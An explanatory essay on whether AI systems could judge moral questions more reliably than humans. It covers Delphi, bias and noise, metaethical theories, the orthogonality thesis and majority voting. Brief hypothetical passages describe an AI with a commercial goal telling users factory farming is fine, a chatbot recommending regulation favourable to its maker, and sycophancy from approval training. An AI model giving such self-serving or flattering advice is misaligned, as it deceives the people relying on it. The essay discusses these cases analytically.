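# Whether advanced AI could become a more reliable moral judge than humans

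## What it means to ask for a more reliable moral judge

A moral judge is a person, group or system that gives verdicts on what is right, wrong, better or worse in particular cases. Examples include a hospital ethics committee, an advice columnist, and a friend who tells you that you owe your sister an apology. Chatbots now do this too, when people describe a family quarrel or a dilemma at work and ask what they ought to do. The question is whether an AI system, today's or a much more advanced one, could get such cases right more often than human beings do. Philosophers were discussing this before machines could converse well, and much of their disagreement comes from what they take "right", "more often" and "human beings" to mean.

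### From a remark in 2003 to working systems

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, considered superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He wrote that a superintelligence could do ethics better than human thinkers to the extent that ethics is "a cognitive pursuit". He limited this claim to ethical questions in so far as they have correct answers that one can reach by reasoning and weighing evidence. Somebody who thinks that moral questions have no correct answers, or that people don't find the answers by reasoning, can therefore accept the claim without expecting a superintelligence to be a better moral judge.

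Savulescu and Maslen (2015), in *Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence*, proposed a more modest "moral AI" that would monitor the conditions affecting a person's decisions, point out the person's biases, and advise on the right course of action according to that person's own values. Such a machine could be excellent at judging what follows from someone's principles and still be no help if those principles are bad. Klincewicz (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement*, objected that the design was not robust enough to play a normative role in users' behavior. He preferred a machine that would try to persuade people who respond to reasons, using arguments from moral theories such as Kantianism (which starts from duties) and utilitarianism (which starts from total well-being).

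*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes Delphi, a system trained on 1.7 million crowdsourced verdicts about everyday situations to predict people's verdicts on new ones. Delphi labelled killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. On situations that were not in its training data, its verdicts matched human judgment 92.8% of the time, against 60.2% for GPT-3, then a leading general-purpose model. The public demo drew over four million queries. Visitors soon found weaknesses, and a disclaimer went up within days. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children as okay and $15 billion as wasteful, and users easily prodded it into racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers.

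Jiang and colleagues conceded the biases and inconsistencies, and described their aim as descriptive, meaning that they wanted to predict what people judge rather than work out what is right. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) criticizes the system on this point. It argues that if the training works, the system's answers should resemble a poll of the people who supplied the data, and that nobody could reasonably expect the system to do more than mimic them.

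The chatbots of 2026 acquire their moral opinions less directly than Delphi did. Developers first train a language model to predict text, including a huge amount of writing in which people praise, blame, excuse and argue with each other. They then train it further on feedback. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* describes one method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which shifts the model's probabilities towards answers that human evaluators find desirable. Sometimes another model does the grading, using principles that people wrote. Human moral judgment therefore enters through the text, the raters and the company's staff. *Governing AI through character*, a study of public documents from Anthropic (the company that makes the Claude models), finds the company's judgments embedded in its choice of principles, prompts, labels and thresholds. Developers can't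 train the model on a verified set of correct moral answers, because nobody has one. Training on approval is also known to cause sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

In June 2026, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog argued in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that humanity should eventually give most high-stakes decisions to AIs that revise their values through moral reflection, once those AIs are aligned, coherent and well tested.

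### Judging well, acting well, and being in charge

A proposal like that needs much more than a good moral judge. People often act against their own moral verdicts. A father can conclude, on excellent grounds, that shouting at his children is wrong, and still shout when he comes home tired and hungry. Machines could also act against their verdicts. Bostrom treated the quality of a superintelligence's moral thinking and its motivations as separate matters, and said that its designers would have to specify the motivations. His stock example of an arbitrary goal is manufacturing paperclips, and there is no obvious reason why a machine with only that goal could not write superb answers to an ethics exam.

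Sparks, in *Machines and Moral Judgment*, points out that people often use "moral judgment" for any judgment that matters morally, such as a risk score, a diagnosis or a driving decision. A car that brakes for a pedestrian does something morally important without judging whether it is right or wrong. Sparks wants to use the term more strictly. On his account, a system that takes "right" to mean "maximizes utility", and cannot consider whether maximizing utility would be right, doesn't make moral judgments at all. Even a system that does make them may get them wrong. Most experimental work measures the accuracy of a machine's verdicts without first settling whether the machine meets Sparks's standard.

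A moral adviser also needs people to take its advice. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, argue that inspiring people to act morally improves their motivation, as opposed to merely telling them how to act. A perfectly accurate adviser might therefore leave its users unchanged. Authority requires still more. *AI Moral Enhancement* sorts the proposals in this literature along a range, from AI that supplements human moral judgment to AI that supplants it. Accuracy alone doesn't justify supplanting human judgment. If a stranger had better judgment than you about how to raise your children, you might want to hear from her, but that wouldn't give her the right to decide. You would want to know who had appointed her, how to appeal, and who answers for her mistakes.

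### Reliability, bias and noise

Reliability is how often, or how nearly, a judge's verdicts are correct over a stated range of cases. For yes-or-no verdicts, it can be measured by counting the correct ones. The range needs to be stated because a judge with a good average can still be badly wrong in some cases. For example, a model that judged a thousand broken promises correctly and one massacre incorrectly would have a very good average. Bostrom warned that artificial intellects may easily avoid some human errors while running a higher risk of mistakes "that not even the most hapless human would make".

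Many studies instead ask for a rating, say from 0 to 100 for how wrong an act was, and then two kinds of error matter, bias and noise. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, explain them with teams of friends at a shooting arcade. One team's shots all land off target in the same area, so you could predict where the next shot will go. Bias is error of this kind, which pushes verdicts in the same direction across cases. Noise is scatter, which means that a judge gives different verdicts on cases that deserve the same one, with no pattern that would let you predict the next miss.

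For ratings on a scale the two combine in an exact way. Take each rating and subtract the correct rating, which gives the error for that case. The average of these errors is the bias, and their standard deviation (how far they typically stray from their own average) is the noise. Now square each error and take the average of the squares. The result is the mean squared error, and it always satisfies

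mean squared error = bias² + noise²

The equation follows from writing each error as b + d, where b is the bias and d is that case's deviation from it. The square is b² + 2bd + d², and the middle term averages to zero because the deviations do. In Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman, a psychologist who spent most of his career on bias, calls the equation both "completely trivial" and extremely important. He suspects that noise does more damage than bias in many situations.

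Suppose a person rates acts 5 points too harshly on average, with noise of 12. Her mean squared error is 25 + 144 = 169. A language model is 9 points too harsh on average, with noise of 3, so its error is 81 + 9 = 90. The model is the more biased judge and also the more accurate one. Evidence that a model is biased, even more biased than people, therefore doesn't show that it judges worse. Evidence that a model is consistent doesn't show that it judges better, either: a model with no noise at all and a bias of 15 has an error of 225. (Squaring is itself a choice. It penalizes one large mistake more than several small ones, which seems about right for ethics but is not compulsory.)

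Bias is harder to measure than noise because finding it requires knowing the correct rating. To find noise, researchers need only cases that deserve the same verdict, such as one story in two wordings.

### More reliable than whom?

Suppose three people just like the person in that example rate every case independently. Averaging their ratings leaves their shared bias at 5 but divides the noise by the square root of three.

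| Judge | Bias | Noise | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 5 | 12 | 169 |
| The model | 9 | 3 | 90 |
| Average of three people | 5 | 6.9 | 73 |
| Average of nine people | 5 | 4 | 41 |

So the model is more accurate than each of the three judges alone but less accurate than their average. Asking the model nine times and averaging its answers barely helps (the error falls from 90 to 82, at best), because nearly all of its error is bias. Members of real panels talk to each other, defer to the loudest voice and often share a background, so their errors are not independent and averaging reduces them less. Careful discussion might, however, expose a shared bias that averaging would leave in place.

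The same arithmetic puts a limit on the complaint that Delphi could only mimic its population. A flawless mimic of the population's average verdict would inherit the bias of 5 and none of the individual scatter, for an error of 25. It would be a better judge than a typical member of the population while never improving on the average of them all. (Delphi was not flawless.)

A third candidate for comparison is the professional ethicist. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, an experiment on whether people can tell a model's moral explanations from human ones, suggests making the test harder by taking the human answers from graduate students or faculty in philosophy. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tried something similar in *Discerning What Matters*, and their raters scored professional philosophers no higher than lay people on any of the skills tested.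 The nearly 600 raters, themselves lay people, compared pairs of answers to 12 new moral scenarios that buried the morally relevant facts among irrelevant ones. Some answers came from language models of 2024–25, some from lay people and some from professional philosophers. Three of the six models did significantly worse than the lay people at picking out the facts that mattered; the weakest would win about 41% of such comparisons. In an earlier round, which used scenarios from the published literature and lay people as the only human baseline, no model did significantly worse than the lay people on any skill.

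For each scenario, the researchers collected several lay answers and entered only the best one, so the models were compared with the best of a small group rather than an average person. The raters were also members of the public, who may not reward whatever philosophers do better, if anything. A claim that AI has overtaken "humans" at ethics could mean that it beats a random adult, the best of five adults, a philosopher as scored by non-philosophers, or a committee with a week to think. Some of these claims could be true while others are false.

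### Possible, actual, detectable

People who argue about AI moral judges are often answering different questions. One is whether a machine could in principle be more reliable than people. Benchmark results cannot settle this, because it depends on what moral truth is, if there is any, and on whether good judgment requires feelings or experiences that a machine might lack.

Whether the models of late 2026 are more reliable is a separate, more empirical question, and discussions of it now commonly distinguish moral performance from moral competence. Moral performance means giving morally acceptable answers, for whatever reason. Moral competence is the capacity to give them because of the considerations that justify them. UAB Reporter (2026) interviewed Joshua May, a philosopher who wrote a *Nature* paper on the subject with researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities. May and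 his co-authors argue that existing tests do not establish competence, because models have in effect memorized the standard questions and the commentary on them, and because changing the format from multiple choice to a short open answer can reverse a verdict. They want tests that vary a case in ways that should matter and in ways that shouldn't. For example, protecting a surprise party makes it acceptable to lie to a spouse, but the day of the week makes no difference. May doubts that current systems are competent but thinks that future ones might be. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) replies that recent papers have overstated the empirical evidence against the models, but it leaves open the deeper question of performance and competence.

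Strictly speaking, a model that gives the right verdict on every case in the stated range is reliable on that range, whatever its reasons. But its reasons matter a great deal for predicting how well it will judge cases outside that range, which hospitals and courts will keep encountering.

Even if a model were a more reliable moral judge than humans, people might not be able to tell. When its verdict conflicts with what nearly everyone thinks, the disagreement alone doesn't show which side is wrong. Sparks recalls that majorities have at various times preferred to keep people in subservient roles because of their sex or race. A test from one of those periods that used majority opinion as the answer key would have marked down any judge who objected. Similarly, Kilov and colleagues point out that a system that perfectly predicted how people answer math questions would reproduce their mistakes.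 Yet *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) notes that their own method, like others that try to score moral reasoning as well as verdicts, still depends on a human standard of good reasoning. A better standard would have to come from an account of what makes a moral verdict correct, and philosophers have several incompatible accounts.

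## What "better" means under rival theories of moral truth

Suppose an AI system judges that factory farming is gravely wrong, while most people find it acceptable. Part of this disagreement may be factual, since the AI may know more about how much caged hens suffer. It could have that advantage under any theory of moral truth. But if the disagreement remains after everyone learns the facts, whether the AI could be right and the majority wrong depends on what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. These are the questions of metaethics.

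Philosophers disagree about metaethics partly because moral judgments are odd. Sparks points out that they resemble beliefs, since people who make them are trying to get something right, but also resemble desires, since people generally want to do what they judge to be good. According to a popular doctrine, the Humean theory of motivation, no mental state can be both, because beliefs aim to fit the world while desires aim to make the world fit them. The subject matter is odd too. If caging hens is wrong, it is wrong because of something ordinary, such as the pain it causes, yet "wrong" doesn't just mean "painful", since dentistry can be painful without being wrong. Theorists who emphasize the resemblance to belief tend to conclude that there are moral facts, which a machine might discover, while those who emphasize the resemblance to desire have to explain what a machine could discover.

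### Moral facts that nobody made

Moral realists think that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, clarifies what "independently" means. Many antirealists agree that factory farming could be wrong even if someone now thinks it is fine. Realists go further and say that it could be wrong even if nobody would ever come to think so, however long they reflected. On this view, an AI's moral judgment isn't wrong just because most people disagree with it.

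How an AI could find the moral facts depends on what kind of facts they are. Naturalist realists hold that moral properties are natural properties, in roughly the way that water is H2O. If wrongness consists in something like needless suffering, an AI that measures suffering better than we do can detect wrongness better. Non-naturalists hold that moral facts are irreducible and don't cause anything. No instrument could detect such facts, so the AI would have to reach them as people supposedly do, by reasoning from intuitions. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog is fairly optimistic about this. People know many things they can't verify, such as that the universe did not begin five minutes ago with the appearance of age, and whatever lets them know such things could plausibly be copied in a machine. Bentham's Bulldog gives about a 60% chance that people could ever create an AI able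 to settle important moral questions correctly.

Street argues that if realism were true, people would have no good claim to moral knowledge. Her argument is the best-known version of evolutionary debunking, which tries to undermine a belief by explaining how evolution produced it. She starts from the premise that natural selection has had a huge influence on what people value. Nearly everywhere, people judge that their own survival is worth promoting, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that somebody who helped them deserves help in return. They could have judged the opposite, but creatures attracted to danger would have left few descendants. Selection influenced these judgments indirectly, by shaping unreflective tendencies, some of which we share with chimpanzees. People later built explicit judgments on top of them. If we had evolved more like lions, a man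 might feel that the situation called for killing another man's children.

A realist has to explain how the evolutionary history of our judgments relates to the moral truth. If there is no relation, it would be a fluke if evolution had led our judgments to the truth. Street argues that reflection would not fix this, because people can only test an evaluative judgment against other evaluative judgments, which have the same history. She compares this to sorting contaminated materials with contaminated tools.

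According to what Street calls the tracking account, our ancestors survived partly because they could recognize moral truths. She treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks a simpler one is better. On the simpler hypothesis, judging that they should return favors helped our ancestors because it led them to do so, and that kept the favors coming. The explanation doesn't require the judgment to be true, just as a Venus flytrap can snap shut on insects without grasping any truths about them. Street concludes that we should give up realism, but not that we know nothing about right and wrong.

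This argument applies to the AI's view as well as the majority's. Evolution explains why people tolerate factory farming, since caring about kin and neighbors helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, and caring about chickens mostly didn't. If the AI can disregard the majority's view for that reason, its own view is open to the same objection. The AI's case starts from the badness of pain, and evolution explains our attitude to pain at least as well. Anyone who wants to debunk partiality towards our own species but keep the concern about suffering needs a further reason for treating them differently.

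The problem also applies to a language model, which did not evolve but learned its moral verdicts from the writing of people whose judgments evolution had shaped. Developers then adjusted the model until raters liked its answers, and Street's contrast applies to this step too. A verdict against factory farming may have survived training because it is true and the raters can recognize moral truth, or only because the raters approve of it. The second explanation is simpler, and it works equally well for false verdicts. Sparks warns that machines trained to predict the judgments of imperfect humans at a particular time and place could freeze moral thought there, and he cites our present treatment of animals as something a majority can get horribly wrong.

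Extra reasoning power doesn't obviously help. If people can't correct their moral beliefs because the judgements they reason with are also distorted, a machine that reasons with the same judgements may only reach the same errors faster. Bentham's Bulldog concedes a similar point, that a reasoner who starts from mistaken beliefs might reflect until they are consistent and still be wrong. Keeping human moral opinions out of the training data wouldn't solve the problem either, because the machine's starting points would then come from some other process, and realists would have to explain why that process led towards the truth. The argument removes the grounds for trusting either the AI or the majority, so it doesn't show that the AI is the worse judge.

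Realists have answers. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the tracking account against the three main objections to it. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that Street's dilemma adds nothing to the worries realists already had, because they can accept one side of it if pain is usually bad and the other side if it isn't. If pain is usually bad, on this argument, evolution pushed our judgments towards the truth when it made us hate pain, without anybody having to detect a moral fact. If it isn't, human morality was badly mistaken anyway and a realist should be a skeptic.

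This reply is good but conditional, because it assumes that pain is bad and so can't show that it is. If pain is bad, the AI's verdict on factory farming starts from a sound premise, and any mistake must lie in how the AI applies that premise. A machine could plausibly do that kind of work better than humans.

### Truths that reflection would settle

Constructivists hold that moral truths are fixed by what agents would accept after some ideal process of reflection or agreement. In one version that Street describes, you have a reason to do something if you would judge so in reflective equilibrium, the state you reach by adjusting your principles and your verdicts on cases until they fit together. People can be badly wrong on this view, since hardly anybody has finished reflecting. Most people in the example society may already believe that nobody should hurt a dog for a trivial pleasure. If,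 on reflection, they couldn't say why a pig is different, they are wrong about factory farming now.

If moral truth depends on what someone would value after reflection, the answer may vary with whose reflection counts. If it is humans' own, an AI might be able to predict what they would conclude before they know it themselves. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that truths of this kind would be easier for an AI to ascertain, because one can verify what people would care about in other circumstances. Such predictions can be partly tested. For example, researchers could ask a thousand people about poultry farming, give them a month off work, the best arguments on both sides and a visit to a poultry shed, and then ask them again. But nobody can run the ideal version of this experiment, and people might reach different conclusions depending on which argument they heard first.

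If moral truth depends on what people would want after all possible reflection, an AI that predicts this could be more reliable than people are now, but not more reliable than they would be after that reflection, because their reflective views set the standard. If the AI judges that a society should give up bacon, but most of its members would still want to eat it after all possible reflection, the AI is wrong about what they have reason to do.

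Kantian constructivists hope to avoid having to choose between the human's reflection and the AI's. They root moral obligations in rational agency itself and not in anybody's desires, so that, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* explains, the obligations bind all rational beings. A human, a machine and a Martian would all reach the same duties if they reasoned well enough, and the best reasoner would be the best moral judge. (Hens are not obviously rational beings, and Kantians disagree about what we owe them, so the AI might still have a hard time with this particular case.)

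The usual counterexample is a thoroughly coherent version of the emperor Caligula who seeks to maximize suffering. *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen, 2016) recalls that the philosopher Allan Gibbard used this example to answer Christine Korsgaard, a leading Kantian. This Caligula understands what torture feels like, and his cruelty doesn't contradict any of his other commitments, so he would find nothing to correct however long he reflected.

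Street, a Humean constructivist, has discussed the same case. Humeans deny that reasoning as such commits anyone to particular values, so they can't accuse Caligula of a mistake in reasoning. According to a reader's comment on a post by exapologist (2013), part of Street's reply is that we should set aside our linguistic intuitions about specifically moral reasons, which may differ from the reasons someone has overall. We could then still call Caligula wicked while admitting that he has no reason of his own to stop.

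Humean constructivists hold that an agent's reasons depend on its own values. If they call an AI a more reliable moral judge than humans, they must therefore mean that it is more reliable about *our* reasons. An AI with Caligula's values would know exactly how much hens suffer on factory farms, delight in it, and recommend more of it. Yet it would do better by the standard of its own reflective equilibrium than nearly every human does by theirs, since most of us hold a mix of half-examined commitments.

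### Truth relative to a framework

According to relativists, a moral claim is true or false only relative to some framework, such as the norms of a culture. In the crudest version, whatever most members of a society approve of is right for them. An AI that disagrees with most of a society about factory farming is then wrong by definition, as was every reformer whose views were initially in the minority.

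A subtler relativist judges a society's practices by its deeper principles. Suppose a society's laws forbid cruelty to animals but exempt farms, and nobody can justify the exemption in a way that fits the rest of what they believe. Everyday practices may then be wrong by the society's own principles. An AI that understood those principles as a whole could notice this, and would be a better moral judge than the average citizen in the way that a constitutional lawyer is better at interpreting the constitution. The judgment that these practices are wrong would be false in a society without such principles.

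A relativist can call the AI more reliable only relative to a particular moral framework. This complicates evaluating a model trained on text from hundreds of cultures, because somebody has to choose which framework to score it by. The AI also couldn't show that a society that bans factory farming has made moral progress, except by the standards of some framework.

### Attitudes that might be mistaken

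Expressivists think that moral claims express attitudes or plans rather than describe facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectivism and quasi-realism* explains Simon Blackburn's view with the example of Jane, who sees two youths hurting a cat and thinks that it is impermissible. The youths and the cat's suffering are really there, but on Blackburn's account Jane projects the impermissibility onto the scene from her own response to it.

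If moral judgments express attitudes, as expressivists hold, a system that only predicts which sentences people will approve of doesn't condemn factory farming, even when it outputs "factory farming is wrong". It would need attitudes, or plans that serve the same function. If it had them, an expressivist could still say "the AI is right and most people are wrong". Blackburn's quasi-realism is an attempt to justify using words like "true" and "mistaken" without relying on moral facts. But anyone who says the AI is right to condemn factory farming is condemning it too. To call the AI a reliable judge in general is to endorse the way it forms attitudes, perhaps because it is well informed, patient and impartial.

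You would defer to such a judge against your own opinion only if you thought your opinion might be mistaken, but it isn't clear what "mistaken" could mean for an expressivist. The usual answer is that thinking you might be mistaken means worrying that your attitude wouldn't survive improvements, such as more information or imagination. In *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* (2007), Egan accepts that this explains many of our concerns about error. For example, a woman who doesn't mind factory farming can suspect that a week's work in a poultry shed would change her mind.

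Egan's objection concerns stable attitudes, which would survive every change that their owner would count as an improvement. The woman can easily think that someone else's stable attitude is wrong, such as Caligula's taste for suffering. But if her own tolerance of factory farming is stable, she can't think that it is wrong, because "wrong" was supposed to mean that it wouldn't survive improvement. She therefore has a guarantee against fundamental moral error, which she can reach by reflection alone and which she denies to everyone else. If Egan is right, she can treat the AI as a better judge on questions where its arguments might change her mind, but where they disagree fundamentally, she can't coherently suspect that it is right.

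Blackburn replied in 2009 that expressivists don't have to accept the guarantee. The woman's attitude might survive every change she could recognize as an improvement and still be wrong, because she may be poor at recognizing improvements. Insisting that whatever she is stuck with must be true would express a rather smug attitude, which she is free to reject. *Gibbardian Humility* (2014) also treats smugness as the central issue, and argues that thinking about this vice and the corresponding virtue can ease Egan's worry.

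On Blackburn's view, the woman can say that the AI may see something about hens that she never will, but this doesn't give her a way to tell when it does. She would have to start from the signs of good judgment she already accepts, check whether the AI has them, and decide how far to trust it on that basis. Philosophers still disagree about whether expressivists are entitled to this modesty.

### If no moral claim is true

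Error theorists, most famously J. L. Mackie and Richard Joyce, think that people who make moral claims are trying to state facts, but that there are no moral facts. On this view, the AI's claim that factory farming is gravely wrong is untrue, and so is its opponents' reply that people have a moral right to eat cheap chicken. A machine that declined to answer any moral question would make no moral errors, but that is little reason to consider it a better judge.

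Under error theory, one judge can still know more about hens than another, contradict itself less often, or be more useful. Usefulness depends on who is being helped, since advice that gets a family through dinner with a vegan daughter may not help chickens. An error theorist who hates suffering could have excellent reasons to consult the AI about factory farming, while treating its use of the word "wrong" as a mistake to ignore.

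Error theory rests on a disputed interpretation of moral language. Mackie and Joyce think that moral claims purport to have an authority over people that doesn't depend on their aims, and that nothing has such authority. *Errors upon Errors* (Finlay 2010) defends an earlier objection to this view against Joyce, who had found Finlay's interpretation of morality implausible. If ordinary speakers mean something more modest, many of their moral claims could be true, and it would again make sense to ask whether AI or humans get more of them right.

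### Whether intelligence brings moral insight

Even if "better" has a clear meaning, greater intelligence might not make a machine better. Oxford University Press's *What might superintelligences value?* (2015) traces this dispute to Hume and Kant. Humeans think learning about the world can show you how to satisfy your desires but not what to desire ultimately. Kantians think that some things are worth wanting and others aren't, and that the desires of rational beings will converge as they learn more. If the Kantians are right, and if intelligence brings the kind of rationality they have in mind, smarter machines will tend to be more moral. The second condition is a big assumption, because a machine could be superb at chess, engineering and war without being rational in Kant's sense.

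In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gave the Humean side its standard modern statement, the orthogonality thesis. It holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goals could be, meaning the goals it pursues for their own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, so a machine could be extremely intelligent and have counting the grains of sand on Boracay as its only final goal.

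The orthogonality thesis doesn't require Hume to be right about motivation. Even if some beliefs motivate people by themselves, a machine might never acquire those beliefs, or might have a stronger desire that overrides them. Bostrom adds that even if there are objective moral facts that motivate everyone who fully understands them, a machine could be brilliant at planning and still lack the ability to understand them. Such a machine would judge moral questions poorly as well as being unmoved by them. But the thesis is only about which minds are possible, and doesn't show what a machine trained on human writing is likely to be like.

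In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, Dung (2024) defends Bostrom's thesis but grants that smarter people should, other things equal, be better at moral reasoning. He cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis. This seems like weak evidence, because many of the scientists who fled were Jewish and needed no special insight to oppose Hitler, and two Nobel laureates in physics, Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, were ardent Nazis.

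Dung's main point holds either way, because it concerns what a machine cares about, not how well it judges. If all you want is for your football team to win, you have no reason to start wanting the other team to win. Likewise, in most situations a bad final goal would give a machine no reason to replace it with a moral one, even if the machine knew which goal was moral. It could correctly judge that factory farming is wrong and still run factory farms. This matters even to people who only want advice, because a machine that knows factory farming is wrong but has the goal of selling chicken has a reason to tell them it is fine.

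Petersen tries to show that a superintelligence could become ethical on its own, using premises he thinks Bostrom already accepts. Real goals are too complicated to write down in advance. "Maximize paperclips" leaves open whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometers long, or clips too flimsy to hold paper. The machine must therefore learn what its final goal is. But learning requires a standard of correctness, and any standard for judging final goals looks like a deeper final goal. Petersen proposes coherence as the standard. The machine fills in its vague goal by fitting it together with everything else it believes and wants, and it can revise any part. *Machines learning values* (Petersen 2020) still lists the difficulty of finding a standard among the philosophical problems facing value learning.

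Petersen then argues that coherence extends over time, so a coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves. He borrows Street's character Hortense, who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. She books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on anesthetic, but may need to hire thugs to drag her there, because when Tuesday comes she will care very much. Software that can copy and rewrite itself has no sharp line between its future selves and its descendants. Petersen thinks the line is equally blurred in the other direction, between the machine's goals and its designers' goals, and then between the designers' goals and everybody else's. The machine therefore looks for coherence among the goals of all creatures, and he thinks this plausibly just is ethical reasoning.

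It is doubtful that learning where your goals came from would lead you to adopt the goals of whoever or whatever gave them to you. People know that evolution shaped them to reproduce, and they use contraception anyway. Another problem is that the hens enter the argument only at the very end. If the designers and most of their neighbors want cheap chicken, a machine that inherits its goals this way could easily side with the majority. Petersen gives about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical, and he admits that his argument would not apply to a machine with a goal simple enough to write down.

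If intelligent machines converged on the correct values, people might not like the result. The Oxford University Press piece calls it illicitly anthropocentric to assume that those values would favor us, since superintelligences might discover that human beings don't matter. An AI that overrules the majority about chickens might later overrule it about people, and a realist would have to accept that it could be right both times. People would struggle to tell from the outside whether a machine had found the correct values or was a coherent Caligula, and which evidence could help them depends on the theory of moral truth they accept.

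| View | What a "better" judge does | Evidence that would count |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | Matches attitude-independent moral facts more often | Agreement among judges whose errors would have different causes; a credible account of how the judge could track the facts |
| Humean constructivism | Knows better what particular people would accept after ideal reflection | People with more time, facts and arguments move towards verdicts that the judge gave earlier |
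| Kantian constructivism | Works out more accurately what every rational agent must accept | Derivations that other reasoners can check |
| Relativism | Applies a stated framework more accurately | Agreement with the framework's most competent interpreters |
| Expressivism | Forms attitudes in ways that the speaker endorses | Signs of knowledge, imagination and impartiality; past disagreements in which the speaker came round to its view |
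| Error theory | Gets no more moral truths right, but may be better informed, more consistent or more useful | Factual accuracy, fewer contradictions, results for a stated purpose |

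## Theoretical arguments that a machine could surpass human judgment

On almost every theory of moral truth, some judge could do better than people do now. The usual argument that a machine could be that judge starts from what goes wrong when people do the judging:

1. Fatigue, self-interest, partiality, narrow information and inconsistency distort human moral verdicts.
2. A machine could lack these distortions, or have less of them.
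3. It would not add distortions of its own that are as bad or worse.
4. So a machine could be a more reliable moral judge than humans.

The conclusion is only about what could happen, so premises 2 and 3 need to hold for some machine that people could build, not for every machine or for today's machines.

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) argue in *The Artificial Moral Advisor* that humans are bad at processing information and at sticking to their own principles. People who fear an outcome think it more probable than it is, and racist intuitions distort the judgments of people who sincerely believe in equality. In the 1990s, governments responded to outbreaks of bubonic plague in India and Zaire with military quarantines, but not to HIV, tuberculosis or malaria, which caused more illness and death.

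Giubilini and Savulescu base their model of a better judge on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", who knows every non-moral fact, can picture all of them at once, and is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. Critics objected that no human being fits this description. Giubilini and Savulescu reply that software could help people get closer to it. Like the moral AI that Savulescu and Maslen proposed, their software would take its moral principles from the user, although built-in filters would exclude a few bad ones. In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) list ignorance, confusion and bias as human failings. They propose a hybrid of top-down and bottom-up methods and use the allocation of donor kidneys as their test case.

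Bentham's Bulldog makes a bolder version of the argument in a June 2026 essay on handing decisions to AI, written for the research organization Forethought. The essay argues that machines could be far more virtuous than people, as well as smarter and faster, because evolution shaped people without regard for morality, whereas developers can aim for it directly. It adds that practically every past society committed grave wrongs that it considered normal, and that it would be suspicious if ours were the first exception. People who only consulted an AI would still overrule it in some of the cases where it was right, just as an amateur who could veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves would not improve his game. Even so, Bentham's Bulldog wants the AI to make good low-stakes decisions first, such as in running a company, and suggests asking professional philosophers whether it is better at philosophy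 than the best humans.

### Where the critics disagree

Some critics reject premise 1 because they don't think everything on the list is a distortion. A mother who thinks she ought to save her own son before a stranger's is partial, but many people would think less of her judgment if she weren't. Many psychologists also consider emotion essential to morality, which would mean that a judge without emotion is impaired. Giubilini and Savulescu answer that emotions matter for the job they do. Disgust, for example, quickly flags things that might be wrong, and they think software could do that job better and without the prejudice.

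Experimenters mostly challenge premise 2. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* lists several studies in which language models kept or amplified human biases.

Premise 3 has the most varied opponents. Bostrom warns of mistakes that no human would make. Some philosophers think a judge needs consciousness, since lacking it might damage a machine's judgment more than tiredness damages ours. A machine with no interests of its own may also serve the interests of its maker. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, the researcher Carl Shulman imagined asking ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI and getting a recommendation very favorable to OpenAI.

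Street's evolutionary argument challenges the four steps' unstated assumption that human judgment would be roughly right without the distortions. If evolution shaped our moral starting points independently of moral truth, even a rested, impartial and well-informed judge could be consistently wrong.

### Averaging out noise

Even if one accepts all the premises, it is puzzling how existing language models could judge better than humans. They get their moral opinions from human writing and human raters, so one would expect them to pick up the distortions in human judgment too.

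The best-understood way a machine could surpass human judgment is by averaging many people's judgments. In the 18th century the Marquis de Condorcet worked out how often a majority is right. Suppose that 101 people judge a yes-or-no question independently, and that each has a 60% chance of being right. On average 60.6 of them will be right, with a standard deviation of √(101 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 4.9. The majority is wrong only if 50 or fewer are right, which is about two standard deviations below the average, so the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each person has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time.

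| Number of independent judges | Majority is right if each is right 60% of the time | Majority is right if each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Real people are better on some questions than on others. Suppose each person is right 70% of the time on three quarters of all questions, but only 30% of the time on the remaining quarter, where they share a prejudice. Each person still scores 60% overall. But a majority vote of 101 people gets nearly all of the ordinary questions right and nearly all of the prejudiced ones wrong, so it scores about 75%, not the 98% it would score if each person were independently right 60% of the time on every question. On the prejudiced questions, the majority does much worse than its individual members. Adding a million more people wouldn't help because, as with ratings, a larger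 group cancels out random errors but not a shared bias.

A language model can reproduce the result of this kind of vote without anyone counting the votes. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on records of human chess games without giving them the rules. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, and another only on games by players rated up to 1300, yet both played at about 1500.

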